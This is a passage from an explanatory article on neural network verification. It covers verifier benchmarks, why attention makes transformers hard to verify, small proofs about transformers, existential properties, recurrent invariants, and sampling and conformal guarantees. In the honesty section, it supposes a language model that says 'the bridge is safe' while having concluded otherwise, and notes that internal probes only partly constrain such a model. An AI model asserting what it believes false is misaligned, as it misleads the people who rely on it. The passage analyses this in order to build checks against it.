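The share of timeouts depends heavily on how researchers choose their queries. Zhang and colleagues picked balls of a size that forced their basic verifier to split the problem. On three image networks with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN solved only 176 of 512 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, running on a CPU without the GPU it is designed for. Their tool, Oliva, first visits the sub-problems most likely to contain a counterexample, and its greedy version solved 377. A different search on the same machine could therefore solve many of the queries that α,β-CROWN left open.

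Transformers become hard to verify at a much smaller size because of attention, the operation that lets each part of the input influence the others. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input. If the ranges of both factors double, the error of the McCormick bounds quadruples, and the next layer starts from the wider ranges that result. The developers of α,β-CROWN kept the competition's vision transformers to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to bound. These models classify only about 60% of images correctly. The common "base" version of the vision transformer has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the competition models.

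VGG16 is larger still, but some of its 18 queries vary only one pixel value, while others vary all 150,528. Each of the roughly 3.2 million neurons in the first layer takes input from a 3 × 3 patch of the image, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of them, and the rest stay constant. The effect spreads in later layers, but the input region is only a line segment, and many neurons may never change sign along it. Verifying a query on this network, which has 138 million parameters, is therefore weak evidence of how large a network a tool can handle in general.

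### What anyone has proved about language models

A language model combines these difficulties. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes them through many layers of attention. Checking every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token prompts.

Published proofs concern much smaller systems and narrow properties. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), Bonaert and colleagues verified that small sentiment-classifying transformers give the same answer when words are replaced with synonyms. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of tiny transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. They shortened the proofs by first working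 out how the transformers compute the answer. The safeNLP proofs do not cover the language model itself. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by NeuralSAT's developers whose subtitle begins "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models", so work on larger models has started.

None of the first three results covers the free text that a full-size model writes. Each token the model chooses becomes part of its next input, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs in sequence. A verifier would have to track every choice the model might make, much as reachability tools track a controller from step to step, but with up to 50,000 possible branches at each step.

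### "For every x there is a y"

Some properties are hard to verify because of their logical form, even on small networks. Suppose a bank promises that every refused applicant could get a loan by changing something within their control. Formally, for every applicant with a score below 0.5, there is a permitted change that raises the score to at least 0.5. A counterexample is an applicant whom no permitted change would help. Running the network once cannot confirm a counterexample, because the proof must cover all the permitted changes. Each step of the search for a counterexample therefore contains its own verification problem.

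One way around this is to fix y in advance as a function of x. If the bank always advises applicants to borrow 10% less, the verifier can check whether any refused applicant would still be refused after following that advice, which is an ordinary query about two runs of the network. If none would, the original promise holds as well. If some would, different advice might still help them, so one can divide the applicants into groups and choose advice for each. Someone has to come up with the advice before the verifier can check it.

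A few properties of this form are easy to check, including the earlier one that the cruise-control network can produce every acceleration between −3 and 1. A ReLU network is continuous, so if it outputs −3 or less at one point in a box and 1 or more at another, it must also output every value in between. Two ordinary searches, one for each point, are therefore enough. Froese and colleagues use a similar fact for surjectivity, the property that a network with one output can produce every real number, which holds exactly when the same network without its offsets has both a positive and a negative output. This shortcut works only for a single output, because a network with two outputs can reach all four corners of a square without reaching its centre.

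### Unbounded time and properties nobody can state

A Lyapunov or barrier function reduces a claim about all future time to a claim about one step, but only if someone can find a suitable function. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next, raise a similar problem. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) searches for invariants, which are linear limits on the memory that hold at every step up to a chosen number. This method proved a network with eight memory units robust on all 25 test inputs over two steps, but on only two of the 25 over eight steps. Linear invariants were too weak to prove the other 23 cases, though the network may still be robust on them. Nobody knows what a useful invariant would look like for a system that writes text.

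A specification of honesty has to refer to something inside the network. Suppose two language models both answer "the bridge is safe", but one has concluded that it is safe and the other has concluded that it isn't. If they respond identically to every prompt, no condition on inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

VNN-LIB 2.0 allows conditions on hidden layers, so a specification could include a probe, a small classifier trained to estimate from the hidden values whether the model treats a statement as true. The specification could require that the model never assert a statement when the probe outputs "false". A verifier could check this on a small enough network, but the proof would cover only the probe's output. It would establish honesty only if the probe is right on every input in the region, just as a proof over generated images depends on the generator. Terms such as "harmful" and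 "manipulative" pose a related difficulty because whether they apply depends on the reader and the situation as well as the text.

### Guarantees from random samples

When a proof is out of reach, the main alternative is to sample. If m independent random inputs include no violation, the property fails on at most about 3/m of inputs, with 95% confidence. Three million samples without a violation therefore support a failure rate of at most one in a million. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of parameters or input variables, so it works for a network with ten neurons and for a language model, as long as someone can run the network and judge each result. It assumes that the samples come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use.

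Conformal prediction uses samples to estimate a region that contains most outputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV offers it for networks and inputs too large for its other methods, and n2v, a new version of NNV written in Python, offers it too. A simple form has three steps:

1. Choose a score for each run, such as the distance between the output and a fixed reference output.
2. Draw 999 random inputs, run the network on each, and record the largest score.
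3. Draw a ball around the reference output with that score as its radius. If the ball contains no unsafe output, accept the property.

If a new input comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds all the others with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The new output therefore lies in the ball, and is safe, with a probability of at least 99.9%. This argument requires only exchangeability, which means that swapping the new input with any of the 999 would not change the probabilities, so it works without knowledge of the network or the distribution.

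The 99.9% is an average over all the samples the user might have drawn. For a particular sample of 999, the ball has a 37% chance of covering less than 99.9% of outputs. To be 95% confident of at least that coverage, the user needs a sample of about 3,000.

The result is weaker than a proof even when exchangeability holds, because it allows some violations and doesn't show where they are. Suppose a network with 20 inputs fails only when every input is in the top tenth of its range. Uniform random sampling finds such a case about once in 10^20 draws, but an attacker who follows the network's gradient may find one in a few steps. Exchangeability fails when someone chooses inputs deliberately, when the weather changes, or when a new sensor is installed.

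Repetition weakens the guarantee further. If a controller makes 500 decisions and each is safe with 99.9% probability, the chance of at least one unsafe decision could be as high as 50%. It is better to treat each complete run as one sample, so that the 99.9% applies to the whole run.

Some tools report stronger conclusions from samples than the statistics support. SobolBox, which took part in VNN-COMP 2026, samples the region, searches for extreme outputs starting from the most promising points, and returns "unsat" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. The search can miss the true extremes, and the probability of a miss is not stated.

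Sampling can also handle some properties that verifiers cannot. To test the bank's promise, a program can draw random refused applicants and search for a change that helps each one. If it finds one for 3,000 applicants in a row, then with 95% confidence the promise holds for at least 99.9% of refused applicants in the population sampled. The program doesn't have to prove that no change exists, because it can count every failed search as a violation. Honesty is harder to test this way, because someone would have to decide whether each sampled answer was honest.
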